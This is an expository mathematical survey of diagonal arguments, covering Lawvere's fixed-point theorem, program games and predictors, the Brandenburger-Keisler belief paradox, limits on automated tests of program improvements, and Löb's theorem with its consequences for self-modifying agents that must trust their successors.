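The entries for α in the recursion theorem and the diagonal lemma may not define functions from B to B, as Lawvere's theorem requires. In the recursion theorem, the members of B are functions, so α would have to send the function computed by program n to the function computed by program f(n). This is well defined only if, whenever two programs compute the same function, f sends them to programs that also compute the same function as each other.

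Suppose f leaves even-numbered programs unchanged and replaces each odd-numbered program with one that always outputs 0. Every computable function has both even-numbered and odd-numbered programs, so no single α on functions corresponds to f. Kleene's theorem still applies to f.

*On the Semantics of Intensionality* (2016) explains the mismatch by separating Kleene's two recursion theorems. The first covers changes that depend only on what a program computes, and Lawvere's proof is almost identical to a proof of it. The second, which gives programs access to their own code, also covers changes that depend on the program's text. *The gate of self-address* makes the same distinction, using the example of a method that judges programs by whether their numbers are even.

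Bauer closes the gap by letting α have several values. Given a function g, α returns every function computed by f(n) for some program n that computes g. A fixed point is then a function h that is one of the values α returns for h. This means that some program p computes h and f(p) also computes h, which is what the recursion theorem asserts.

The diagonal lemma has the same difficulty, since P(⌜G⌝) depends on G's wording and equivalent sentences have different codes. This doesn't affect Tarski's theorem, because negation respects provable equivalence. *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories* (2026) handles the problem by including codes in the categorical structure from the start. Its fixed-point theorem includes the classical diagonal lemma as a special case and has essentially the same proof.

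Another solution is to apply the calculation directly to codes. The calculation doesn't need every allowed function to have a row. Yanofsky notes that only functions of the form α(E(x, x)) need one, and Roberts assumes only the row for the α in question. Given that row, the proof is just to set x = a. For programs, the row comes from the operation that pastes a text into a template, and for arithmetic, it comes from the formula that represents substitution. Yanofsky considers these two operations the key to self-reference in programs and formulas, and asks what other operations could play the same role.

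The choice of P needs care too. Yanofsky takes an arbitrary sentence S and applies the diagonal lemma to "if the sentence with code y is true, then S", which gives a sentence C equivalent to "if C, then S". If we assume C, we get S, so "if C, then S" holds without the assumption. This conditional is equivalent to C, so C holds, and therefore S does too. Since S was arbitrary, the argument would prove every sentence. Yanofsky leaves this as a paradox and suggests restricting the formulas to which the lemma applies. Tarski's theorem already imposes the restriction, because no formula of a consistent theory expresses "the sentence with code y is true" for all sentences. The theory can express "the sentence with code y has a proof", and using this formula instead leads to Löb's theorem.

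### How a universal machine avoids the contradiction

Let E(a, x) be the output of program a on input x. An interpreter computes this table, and every computable function appears as a row. A program can also swap 0 and 1, so the flipped diagonal is computable and has its own row. This produces no contradiction, because a program that runs its input on itself and swaps the result never halts when given its own code.

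*A Framework for Universality in Physics, Computer Science, and Beyond* (2023) uses a generalised form of Lawvere's theorem to show that no universal Turing machine can halt on every input. If one did, every computable function from the natural numbers to themselves would have a fixed point, but the function that adds 1 has none.

Real programs can run forever, so B needs a further value, "no answer". Consider programs that output only 0 or 1, and three possible changes of output:

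| Change α | 0 becomes | 1 becomes | No answer becomes | Fixed point | Computable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 1 | 0 | no answer | no answer | yes |
| Always output 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Swap, with 0 as the default | 1 | 0 | 0 | none | no |

A program has to wait for an output before it can swap it. If none arrives, the program waits forever, so the swap α leaves "no answer" unchanged. The program for the flipped diagonal runs forever on its own code, like Fenner's program that reverses its own output, so both sides of E(a, a) = α(E(a, a)) are "no answer".

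If a computable change α always waits for an output before producing its own, "no answer" is a fixed point of α. If α doesn't always wait, it must be constant. Suppose it outputs 0 after t steps without having received anything. It would also output 0 if the answer were a 1 that arrived after t steps. Since α depends only on the answer and not on how long it takes, α must always output 0, so 0 is a fixed point. Every computable α therefore has a fixed point, as the theorem requires.

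The last change in the table has no fixed point, so by Lawvere's theorem no program can compute it. This is the halting problem again, since a program would need to recognise endless runs to replace them with 0. So although the rules of a program game can count an endless run as defection, no program can apply that rule correctly to every opponent.

An extra value helps only if every allowed function leaves it unchanged. Yanofsky illustrates this with the liar paradox, "this sentence is false". One proposed solution, calling the sentence meaningless, leaves a similar paradox in "this sentence is false or meaningless". The corresponding α turns true into false and both false and meaningless into true, so it has no fixed point among the three values. Although English speakers can say that a sentence is meaningless, programs have no general way to detect that a run will never end.

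Higuchi therefore cautions against applying the theorem for ordinary total functions to the interpreter, because the interpreter can exist only if some of its runs may give no answer. *The gate of self-address* agrees that Lawvere's scheme can accommodate runs that never end, once "no answer" counts as a value and α may have several values.

### The step that copies an input

The formula g(x) = α(E(x, x)) uses x twice, so the proof depends on being able to copy an input. Roberts examined which other features of products the proof uses. Products normally come with projections, which are maps that keep one member of a pair and discard the other. The proof doesn't use projections, and it doesn't rely on regrouping or reordering inputs either. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) had already remarked in a footnote that much less than ordinary products would do, provided a suitable diagonal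 map was available.

Roberts gives a category that Lawvere's own statement does not cover. Its objects are countably infinite sets, and its maps are the functions in which each output comes from finitely many inputs. The copying map from x to (x, x) is allowed, because each pair comes from at most one x. The projection from (x, y) to x is not, because each x comes from infinitely many pairs. If F is an allowed function from A × A to the natural numbers, then g(x) = F(x, x) + 1 is also allowed, and it differs from every row of F on the diagonal. The diagonal argument therefore works even though this category lacks the products that Lawvere assumed.

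Yanofsky's variant flips entries that lie off the diagonal, so it avoids applying a row to its own name. It still has to copy x, because one copy determines which row to look in and the other determines the column.

Some formal systems have no general copying map. Linear logic treats premises as resources that a proof cannot normally use twice, and quantum theory rules out any procedure for copying an arbitrary unknown state. Lawrence (2026), in *The No Barber Principle*, argues informally that Lawvere's contradiction can't arise in such a system by the usual route, because the system can't apply x to x. Blocking this proof doesn't show that a system without copying is free of every paradox or limitation, and Lawrence says the paper isn't an attempt to evade Gödel's theorems. The argument also doesn't apply to ordinary programs, because anyone can copy their text.

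## What the diagonal argument rules out for predictors and players

Because a program can obtain its own text, it can also run someone else's predictor on that text. Suppose a program M takes the code of any program and predicts which of two actions, C or D, that program will choose. Kleene's theorem provides a program p that runs M on p's own code and then does the opposite:

| M's prediction for p | What p does | Result |
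|---|---|---|
| C | chooses D | M is wrong |
| D | chooses C | M is wrong |
| none, because M never halts on p | runs forever | M gives no answer |

So M either errs or fails to answer. A correct prediction would be a fixed point of the function that swaps C and D, which has none, like the swap of 0 and 1 in Cantor's theorem.

Other predictors can be right about the contrarian program p. If M always answers, for example, a second predictor can run M on p and reverse the answer. That predictor will fail on its own contrarian program. Every predictor has a program that defeats it, but this argument doesn't produce one program that defeats them all.

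In a program game, a program receives its opponent's code, so a single program can keep every opponent from predicting it correctly. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, describes such a machine. Given the code of an opponent m, it reconstructs its own code, runs m on it, and, if m halts, outputs something other than m's output.

### Programs as rational players

Economists used these constructions to examine the ideal of a player who always finds the best reply. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, complained that for some games one could easily name at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium, each with serious arguments behind it. He proposed modelling players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and letting them exchange their Gödel numbers before play. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, by LaVictoire,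 Fallenstein and colleagues, quotes Binmore as writing that rational behaviour should "include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". A player who does well only against opponents who reason correctly falls short of this standard. At its limit, the standard requires a program that replies optimally to every other program.

Rubinstein, who credits many of the ideas to Binmore and to a 1990 paper by Anderlini, asks whether such a program exists. In his model, each player is a program that receives the opponent's code but not its own. He explains that players can't be arbitrary rules for responding to other players, because if every function from players to actions were a player, there would be as many players as functions, which Cantor's theorem excludes. The model gives each player a default action for when its program never halts or outputs something other than an action. A program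 counts as rational if its action is a best reply to the opponent's action, whatever program the opponent uses.

The answer depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program that always defects qualifies, since defection is the better reply to either action. Rubinstein gives another game in which no program qualifies. Player 1 picks the row, and the default action is b for both players:

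| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: a** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1: b** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: c** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Player 1's best reply to a is a, and to b it is c. Since b is never a best reply, player 1's program m₁ must always halt and output a or c if it is to always play a best reply. Let player 2's program m₂ run m₁ on m₂'s own code. If m₁ plays a, m₂ plays b, and player 1 gets 1 where c would have earned 2. If m₁ plays c, m₂ plays a, and player 1 gets 0 where a would have earned 3. Every m₁ therefore fails to play a best reply against some m₂, however much time and memory it has.

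This m₂ sacrifices its own payoff, because its reply to a earns 2 instead of 3. Anderlini showed that restricting opponents to those who pursue their own interests doesn't remove the problem. In his model, machines receive all the relevant information as input, yet no machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. This holds even when every machine considered is an economic optimiser. Anderlini traced the difficulty to the fact that no procedure can always decide whether a player is rational.

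*Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning, 1992) shows that rational play is possible when the games are restricted as well as the opponents. The agents' algorithms are common knowledge, meaning that both agents know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on. An agent can then play rationally on a natural subset of solvable games against opponents who use rational algorithms, and this leads to a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible for many other combinations of games and opponents, but each requires its own algorithm, so no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

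Some computable strategies have no computable best reply, even when strategies respond to past actions instead of code. Nachbar and Zame show this in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* for many discounted repeated games, in which the same players meet repeatedly and later payoffs count for less.

Rubinstein doubts that we can learn much from results of this kind about the limits of real decision makers. He thinks ordinary shortages of time, memory and information matter more. His definition of rationality also applies to actions, not to the choice of program. By this definition, always defecting is rational against every opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But against the program that cooperates only with its own copies, always defecting leads to mutual defection, while submitting a copy would lead to mutual cooperation, which is better for both players. Binmore regarded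 cooperation in that game as irrational, as LaVictoire and colleagues note, but someone choosing which program to submit could reasonably disagree.

### What Ann believes that Bob assumes

Game theorists more often describe players by their beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, found a diagonal argument that limits these descriptions too. It concerns this situation:

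*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

An assumption here is a strongest belief, one that implies everything else the person believes. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. This leads to a contradiction whether or not she believes that his assumption is wrong. If she does, then what she takes Bob to assume is correct, so she does not believe that his assumption is wrong. If she doesn't, then what she takes Bob to assume is incorrect, so she does believe that it is wrong.

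The formal version replaces beliefs with sets. A belief model gives Ann a set of possible states and Bob another. Each state of one player determines which of the other's states that player considers possible. There is always at least one, and each player has some state in which they rule something out. Now let Y be a set of Bob's states:

- Ann *believes* Y if every state of Bob's that she considers possible is in Y.
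- Ann *assumes* Y if the states of Bob's that she considers possible are exactly the members of Y.

If Bob has three states and Ann considers the first two possible, she assumes the set of those two. She believes both that set and the set of all three. The same definitions apply to Bob's beliefs about Ann.

Bob's assumption about Ann is wrong if he doesn't consider her actual state possible. Let D be the set of Ann's states in which she believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Formally, a state x is in D exactly when, in every state of Bob's that Ann considers possible in x, Bob does not consider x possible. Suppose that in state x₀ Ann believes that Bob assumes D.

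1. If x₀ is in D, take any state of Bob's that Ann considers possible in x₀. In it, Bob considers *all* members of D possible, including x₀. By the definition of D, x₀ is not in D.
2. If x₀ is not in D, then Ann considers possible some state in which Bob considers x₀ possible. But in that state he considers *only* members of D possible, so x₀ is in D.

So none of Ann's states can be like x₀. The proof needs both "all" and "only", and belief gives just the second. Weakening "assumes" to "believes" makes the situation possible. Suppose Ann has the states x₀ and x₁, and Bob has the states y₀ and y₁. In x₀ Ann considers only y₀ possible, and in x₁ only y₁. In y₀ Bob considers only x₁ possible, and in y₁ only x₀. In either of her states, Ann believes that Bob considers only her other state possible, so both of her states are in D. In x₀ she also believes that Bob believes D, with no contradiction.

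In *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Yamada (2026) compares the paradox with Moore's sentence, "p is true and I do not believe p". The sentence can be true, but anyone who believed it would believe p and also believe that they don't believe p. These beliefs are inconsistent only if people who believe something also believe that they believe it. If Ann's beliefs are consistent, she cannot believe "Bob assumes D", whether or not this condition holds. Yamada also observes that every unbelievable statement φ is equivalent to "φ, and I do not believe φ", which makes it a fixed point of the operation that adds the second clause.

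### Which belief models cannot exist

Brandenburger and Keisler call a belief model complete for a language if, whenever a statement in that language about one player is true in some state, the other player has a state in which they assume it. A statement that is true in some state but that the other player never assumes is a hole. They prove that no belief model is complete for a language that contains first-order logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some") applied to the model's own relations of what each player considers possible.

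Suppose a model is complete. If D has a member, then Bob assumes D in some state. This makes "Bob assumes D" a possible statement about Bob, so in some state Ann assumes it and therefore believes it, which is impossible.

The last step is to find a member of D. Let R be the set of Bob's states in which he rules nothing out, S the set of Ann's states in which she believes R, and T the set of Bob's states in which he believes S. By completeness, Bob assumes the trivially true statement in some state, so R has a member. Ann then assumes R in some state, Bob assumes S in some state, and Ann assumes T in some state x.

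If x were in S, every state in T would be in R. Bob would then have a state in which he rules nothing out and still believes S, so S would contain all of Ann's states. T would then contain all of Bob's states, and Bob would never rule anything out, which contradicts the definition of a belief model. So x is not in S. In the states that Ann considers possible in x, Bob considers only members of S possible, so he doesn't consider x possible. Therefore x is in D.

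The proof locates the hole. Every model has one at the trivially true statement, R, S, T, D or "Bob assumes D".

The holes become unavoidable once the players can use the full first-order language to think about each other's beliefs, even if the model has enough states. Cantor's theorem does rule out a model in which the players can assume every nonempty set of each other's states, because there are too many sets. But a first-order language with finitely many basic relations defines only countably many sets, and an infinite model has enough states for all of them. Brandenburger and Keisler even build complete models for such languages when the statements don't mention what the players consider possible.

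This matters to game theory because some explanations of rational play need complete models. Brandenburger and Keisler cite two analyses that use completeness to justify procedures for eliminating strategies. Both lead to backward induction, which solves a game from its last move to its first. If players can use every tool available to the theorist who models them, there are statements they can think about but can't assume.

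### The two-person form of Lawvere's argument

Lawvere's theorem needs a table whose rows and columns have the same labels, but the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox has two sets of states, Ann's and Bob's. Abramsky and Zvesper's *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* combines the two belief relations into one table on Ann's states. The entry E(a, x) is true if, in state a, Ann considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers x possible.

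Suppose that in state x₀ Ann believes that Bob assumes a property p of her states. Then in every state of Bob's that she considers possible, he considers a state of hers possible exactly when it has property p. She considers at least one state of his possible, so E(x₀, x) is true exactly when x has property p, which means that p is row x₀ of the table.

By Lawvere's calculation, for any operation α on truth values, if some x₀ has p(x) = α(E(x, x)) as its row, then E(x₀, x₀) is a fixed point of α. When α is negation, p is the set D. Negation has no fixed point, so no x₀ has D as its row.

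This explains the combination of "believes" and "assumes". Bob has to assume p because the row must match p exactly. Ann only has to believe that he does, because every state of his that she considers possible then contributes the same row. The argument extends to a chain in which Ann believes that a second person believes that a third believes, and so on, until the last person assumes something about Ann. With one person there are no believers, and the hypothesis is a version of the one in Lawvere's theorem.

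### No general test for improvements

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses a contrarian program to show a limit on automatic tests that approve or reject changes to a program. Let p be the current program and q its proposed replacement. A program's score J is 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The replacement q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). A test V receives the code of both programs and always halts with "approve" or "reject". It is sound if it approves only improvements, and complete if it approves every improvement. The theorem is that no computable test is both sound and complete for all p and q.

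For the proof, let p be a program that outputs 0. The recursion theorem provides a program q that runs V on p and its own code, then outputs 0 if V approves q and 1 if V rejects it. If V approves q, then q is no improvement and V is unsound. If V rejects q, then q is an improvement and V is incomplete.

The proof uses a simple score for convenience, but it works for any score that depends only on the function a program computes and ranks some computable function above another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, though their proof also constructs the program on which a given test fails.

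Their second theorem is stronger because it rules out a task that seems easier. A searcher receives p and the code of a generator, a program that produces an endless list of proposed replacements for p. The searcher must always halt, either returning a proposal from the list that improves on p or, if the list contains none, reporting failure. No program can do this for every generator. The counterexample is a generator whose first proposal, q, runs the searcher on p and the generator's own code, then outputs 0 if the searcher returned q and 1 otherwise. All later proposals are copies of p. If the searcher returns q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement. If it doesn't, q outputs 1 and is the only improvement on the list, so the searcher has missed it.

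Hiding the test's code makes the bad proposal harder to find but doesn't remove it. Randomizing the test doesn't help either. If a randomized test always halts and has an error probability of at most one third on every pair, a program can calculate the test's exact chance of approving each pair and use it to build a test without errors, which the diagonal argument rules out. The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show how often a test will be given a proposal that defeats it. They also don't apply to a test that consults a human.

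### What remains possible

A predictor can avoid ever being wrong if it is allowed to give no answer. Rubinstein describes a machine that obtains its own code, runs its opponent on that code and outputs the action the opponent returns, so it answers exactly when the opponent halts. If it meets the machine that no opponent predicts correctly, each waits for the other's output and both run forever. By a version of the halting problem, no predictor can warn of every case in which this happens.

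In some games, a program's failure to halt does no harm. If the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium, each player has a program that always plays a best reply. This program runs the opponent's program with its own code as input and chooses a best reply to the result. If the opponent's program never halts, neither does this one, so both players take their default actions, which are best replies to each other. In the three-row game above, the default actions do not form an equilibrium, because player 1 would gain by switching from b to c.

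A predictor can also avoid the diagonal argument if it only has to handle a restricted class of programs. If every program in the class chooses within T steps, a predictor can run any of them for T steps and always be right. The contrarian program is not in this class, because it would have to run the predictor, which takes more than T steps. Moser and colleagues restore their guarantees similarly. They count an output only if it arrives within T steps, and they limit both the number of proposals and the time taken to generate each one. Checking every proposal then finds an improvement in the bounded score if there is one.

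That score can still mislead. In one of their examples, a program can solve all 2k tasks, but too slowly for any to count. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After k updates, the bounded score has risen from 0 to k, while the number of tasks the program can solve at all has fallen from 2k to k. This example doesn't involve a contrarian program, and a later check with a larger time limit would reveal the loss.

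A test can also give up completeness, for example by approving a change only when it comes with a proof, in a fixed sound system, that it is an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that with their original score such a test is sound but misses infinitely many improvements. A program that uses proofs to approve its successors is also limited in how far it can rely on its own proof system.

For beliefs, the remedy is a language without "not". Brandenburger and Keisler construct models that are complete for a language with "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes". This language can't define the set D, because D's definition says that Bob does *not* consider a state possible. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* connects this with fixed points. Without negation, changing the input of an operation on truth values from false to true can't change its output from true to false.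 On two truth values, only the identity and the two constant operations meet this condition, and each has a fixed point. Abramsky and Zvesper also obtain complete models in several other settings by limiting which sets of states the players can assume. Brandenburger and Keisler leave open whether any language permits complete models for every game and can also express rationality, belief in rationality and the conditions behind the standard solutions of games.

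## Löb's theorem and sentences about their own provability

Fenner's program halts only if it finds a proof that it runs forever, and anyone who trusts PA can work out that it never halts. A small change makes the outcome much less obvious. Let q be a program that searches all finite strings in order for a PA proof of the sentence "q outputs C", which we call φ. If q finds a proof, it outputs C and halts. Otherwise it searches forever. PA proves from q's code that q outputs C exactly when φ has a PA proof, that is, φ ↔ □φ.

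Sentences equivalent to their own provability arise whenever an agent takes an action on finding a proof that it will take that action. Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. When FairBot plays against its own copy, "FairBot cooperates" is also equivalent to its own provability.

The equivalence φ ↔ □φ fits two outcomes. If PA proves φ, then q finds the proof and outputs C, so φ is true. If PA has no proof of φ, then q searches forever and φ is false. Assuming that PA is sound doesn't settle which outcome occurs, because PA proves nothing false in either case. Gödel's undecidable sentence is easier to settle, since soundness is enough to show that it is true and has no proof in PA.

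Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether sentences like φ have proofs. Löb's *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) showed that they always do. So q finds its proof and outputs C.

### Three facts about provability

Löb's argument uses the diagonal lemma and three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions. They hold for all sentences φ and ψ:

| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ | If φ has a proof, PA can verify that it does. |
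| PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | A proof of "if φ, then ψ" and a proof of φ together give a proof of ψ. |
| PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ | If φ has a proof, then "φ has a proof" has one too. |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb formulated these conditions in the same paper, simplifying a list that Hilbert and Bernays had published in 1939. The first condition applies only to theorems of PA. It doesn't make φ → □φ ("if φ is true, then φ has a proof") a theorem for every φ. That conditional is false when φ is Gödel's sentence.

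A formula can be true of exactly the provable sentences and still violate the conditions. Let □′φ mean "φ has a proof, and φ is not the sentence 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, □ and □′ are true of the same sentences. But PA refutes □′(0 = 1) from the definition alone, and it also refutes 0 = 1, so it proves that 0 = 1 is equivalent to its own provability in the sense of □′. Löb's argument doesn't apply because PA can't prove the second condition for □′, which would require ruling out that some φ and "if φ, then 0 = 1" both have proofs. Halbach and Visser, in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I*, describe how the behaviour of such sentences depends on the formula that expresses provability, on the coding and on how the fixed point is obtained.

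### The theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

For the proof, assume that PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". PA then proves each of these lines:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | first condition, line 2 |
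| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | second condition, line 3 |
| 5 | □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ) | second condition |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | third condition |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | lines 4, 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | assumption |
| 9 | □ψ → φ | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ψ | lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □ψ | first condition, line 10 |
| 12 | φ | lines 9 and 11 |

If ψ were about truth instead of provability, it would be the sentence in Curry's paradox, which Yanofsky presents as an apparent proof of every sentence. In that argument, φ follows from "φ is true" with no further assumption. Löb's proof derives □φ at line 7 but needs the assumption at line 8 to get from there to φ, so it proves only those sentences φ for which PA proves □φ → φ.

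The code of q provides the assumption, since q outputs C if a proof of φ exists. The twelve lines then show how to build the proof that q searches for. If the search is limited, the proof must also be short enough for q to find.

Löb's theorem requires only □φ → φ, not the converse, so the result depends on which action a proof would trigger and not on what a program does when it finds no proof. If a program outputs D on finding a proof that it outputs D, the same argument shows that it outputs D. Barasz and colleagues make this point about two copies of FairBot. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, but the copies cooperate because only a proof of cooperation triggers an action.

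### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Let φ be a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥, "if a contradiction has a proof, then it is true", is equivalent to ¬□⊥, "no contradiction has a proof". The sentence ¬□⊥ is the standard way to express the consistency of PA. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □⊥ → ⊥, then PA proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

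So PA cannot refute a Henkin sentence. If PA proved ¬φ, where φ ↔ □φ, it would also prove ¬□φ, and therefore its own consistency.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to PA as an axiom. The new theory proves ¬□φ, which means "PA has no proof of φ". This is equivalent to the new theory being consistent, because ¬φ leads to a contradiction in PA exactly when PA proves φ. The new theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, which means that PA proves φ.

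PA can carry out Löb's argument about itself, so it proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ for every φ. According to the encyclopedia, this principle first appeared as a formula of modal logic, the logic of operators like □, in Smiley's 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics.

### Definitions that can be solved

Provability logic, or GL (for Gödel and Löb), studies □ without the rest of arithmetic. Its formulas contain only variables for sentences, ⊥, the usual connectives and □. GL adds to propositional logic the second derivability condition and □(□φ → φ) → □φ as axioms, and the rule that □φ is a theorem whenever φ is. Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing its variables with arithmetical sentences.

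In 1975, de Jongh and Sambin independently proved a fixed-point theorem for this logic. Call a formula A(p) modalized if p appears in it only inside boxes. For every modalized A(p) there is a formula B, which does not contain p, such that

GL ⊢ B ↔ A(B).

Any two solutions are provably equivalent, so a sentence defined by its own provability has an equivalent description that doesn't mention the sentence.

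The restriction to modalized formulas is necessary because the definition p ↔ ¬p has no solution, and every sentence is a solution of p ↔ p.

The diagonal lemma covers more properties than this theorem, but its fixed points need not be unique. For example, the fixed points of "has an even code" include every sentence with an even code that PA proves and every sentence with an odd code that PA refutes, because PA also proves whether a given code is even or odd. Modalized formulas can't express properties like this, which depend on a sentence's wording. If PA proves that two sentences are equivalent, it also proves that □ of one is equivalent to □ of the other. So, unlike some maps the diagonal lemma allows, the map from G to □G is well defined on classes of provably equivalent sentences, as Lawvere's theorem requires.

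Barasz and colleagues use uniqueness to show that wording doesn't matter for the agents they study. If two arithmetical sentences satisfy the same modalized definition, PA proves them equivalent, however they are written or encoded.

### Finding the solution with a chain of worlds

We can calculate the solution with a kind of truth table that gives each formula a truth value at each of a series of "worlds", numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The connectives work as usual within each world, and □A is true at world n exactly when A is true at every world numbered below n.

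No world comes before world 0, so □A is true there for every A, even for ⊥. World 0 thus represents the possibility, which PA can't exclude, that PA is inconsistent. At world 1, □⊥ is false but □□⊥ is true, so this world represents a consistent PA that proves its own inconsistency. In general, ⊥ preceded by a string of boxes is true at world n exactly when there are more than n boxes. If PA is sound, every such sentence is false in the natural numbers, so they match none of these worlds exactly.

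In a modalized definition, the value of p at each world depends only on lower worlds, so we can fill in the table from left to right:

| Definition | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | true | true | true | true | 0 = 0 |
| p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | true | ¬□⊥ (PA is consistent) |
| p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | false | □⊥ (PA is inconsistent) |
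| p ↔ ¬□□p | false | false | true | true | ¬□□⊥ (PA does not prove its own inconsistency) |

If p ↔ □p, then □p is true at world 0, so p is true there. Then p is true at every world below world 1, so it is true at world 1, and so on up the chain.

For p ↔ ¬□p, the box is again true at world 0, so p is false there. At every later world, □p is false because p fails at world 0, so p is true. These values are the opposite of those for □⊥, which is true only at world 0, so the solution is ¬□⊥.

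For p ↔ □¬p, p is true at world 0 because every boxed sentence is true there. World 0 is accessible from every later world, and ¬p is false at world 0, so □¬p and therefore p are false at every later world. These truth values match the row for □⊥.

PA proves a solution if its row is "true" at every world. If PA is sound, the solution is a true sentence of arithmetic exactly when its row eventually settles on "true". Gödel's sentence, which satisfies p ↔ ¬□p, is true by this test, but PA can't prove it because it is false at world 0. If we add the consistency of PA as an axiom, we can ignore world 0, and the sentence becomes provable.

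Fenner's program halts exactly when PA proves that it doesn't, so "the program halts" satisfies p ↔ □¬p. This sentence is equivalent to the inconsistency of PA, by the table. The program therefore runs forever if PA is consistent, whereas the earlier argument made the stronger assumption that PA is sound.

Every row settles after a known number of steps. A box can change only once along the chain, from true to false, because a formula that fails at one world makes its box false at all later worlds. If no box in the definition changes between one world and the next, none will change afterwards. A definition with k different boxed parts therefore settles by world k. In p ↔ ¬□□p, the boxed parts are □p and □□p, and the row settles at world 2. Arbital's *Modal combat* uses this definition as an example and gives an equivalent solution, but calls it arithmetically false, although the row shows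 that it is true.

A single chain is enough for these definitions because their solutions contain no variables. Formulas with variables require branching arrangements of worlds, where the variables can take different values at different worlds of the same height. According to the encyclopedia, a computer can still decide whether GL proves a given formula by searching finite trees of bounded depth. No program can decide, for every sentence of PA, whether PA proves it.

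The worlds are a device for calculation, but *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* suggests a more intuitive way to think about them. One world is the real situation, the next is what one player imagines about the other, the next is what that imagined player imagines, and so on.

### The obstacle to trusting a successor

Löb's theorem guarantees that q finds its proof, but it also limits what an agent can prove about its own reasoning. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied this limit in agents that build or become other agents. They looked for agents that would approve building successors very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like a tile.

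Suppose an agent acts only on proofs. It performs an action b only after proving, in a theory T that includes PA, that b will achieve a goal G. It is now considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The agent can't check every action the successor might take, especially if the successor will think for longer or know more. It needs a general argument:

1. The successor will perform b only if T proves "if b, then G".
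2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will achieve G.

The second step requires T to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every possible action b, where □ now refers to proofs in T. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular b only if it already proves b → G. This limit, known as the Löbian obstacle, means that the agent can use the second step only for actions it has already shown to be safe, and it doesn't need the step for those.

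Adding the second step to T as an axiom doesn't help. If the axiom covers only proofs in the old theory, it doesn't apply to a successor that uses the new one. If it covers the new theory's own proofs, including any proof of ⊥, the new theory proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. The agent may well be right that T is sound, but it can't prove this in T, and its rule allows it to act only on proofs in T.

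*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the problem to standard logics of knowledge and belief, which usually assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or that an agent never believes a contradiction. If "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" also satisfies the three derivability conditions, and the language contains sentences like ψ, Löb's argument shows that the logic is inconsistent. The paper concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for agents that can reason about themselves in this way. The conclusion doesn't apply to models whose language has no sentences like ψ.

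### Repairs that keep the demand for proof

The simplest fix is to give each successor a weaker theory. PA can prove that any finite set of its axioms is sound, so an agent that uses PA can approve a successor that uses only those axioms. An agent can also start with a stronger theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with added axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₅ can approve one that uses T₄, and so on down to T₀. However, each generation can prove less than the one before, and after a fixed number of generations none of the added axioms are left.

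*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) also describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that give an infinite sequence of agents. Each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's proving power falls below a level set at the start.

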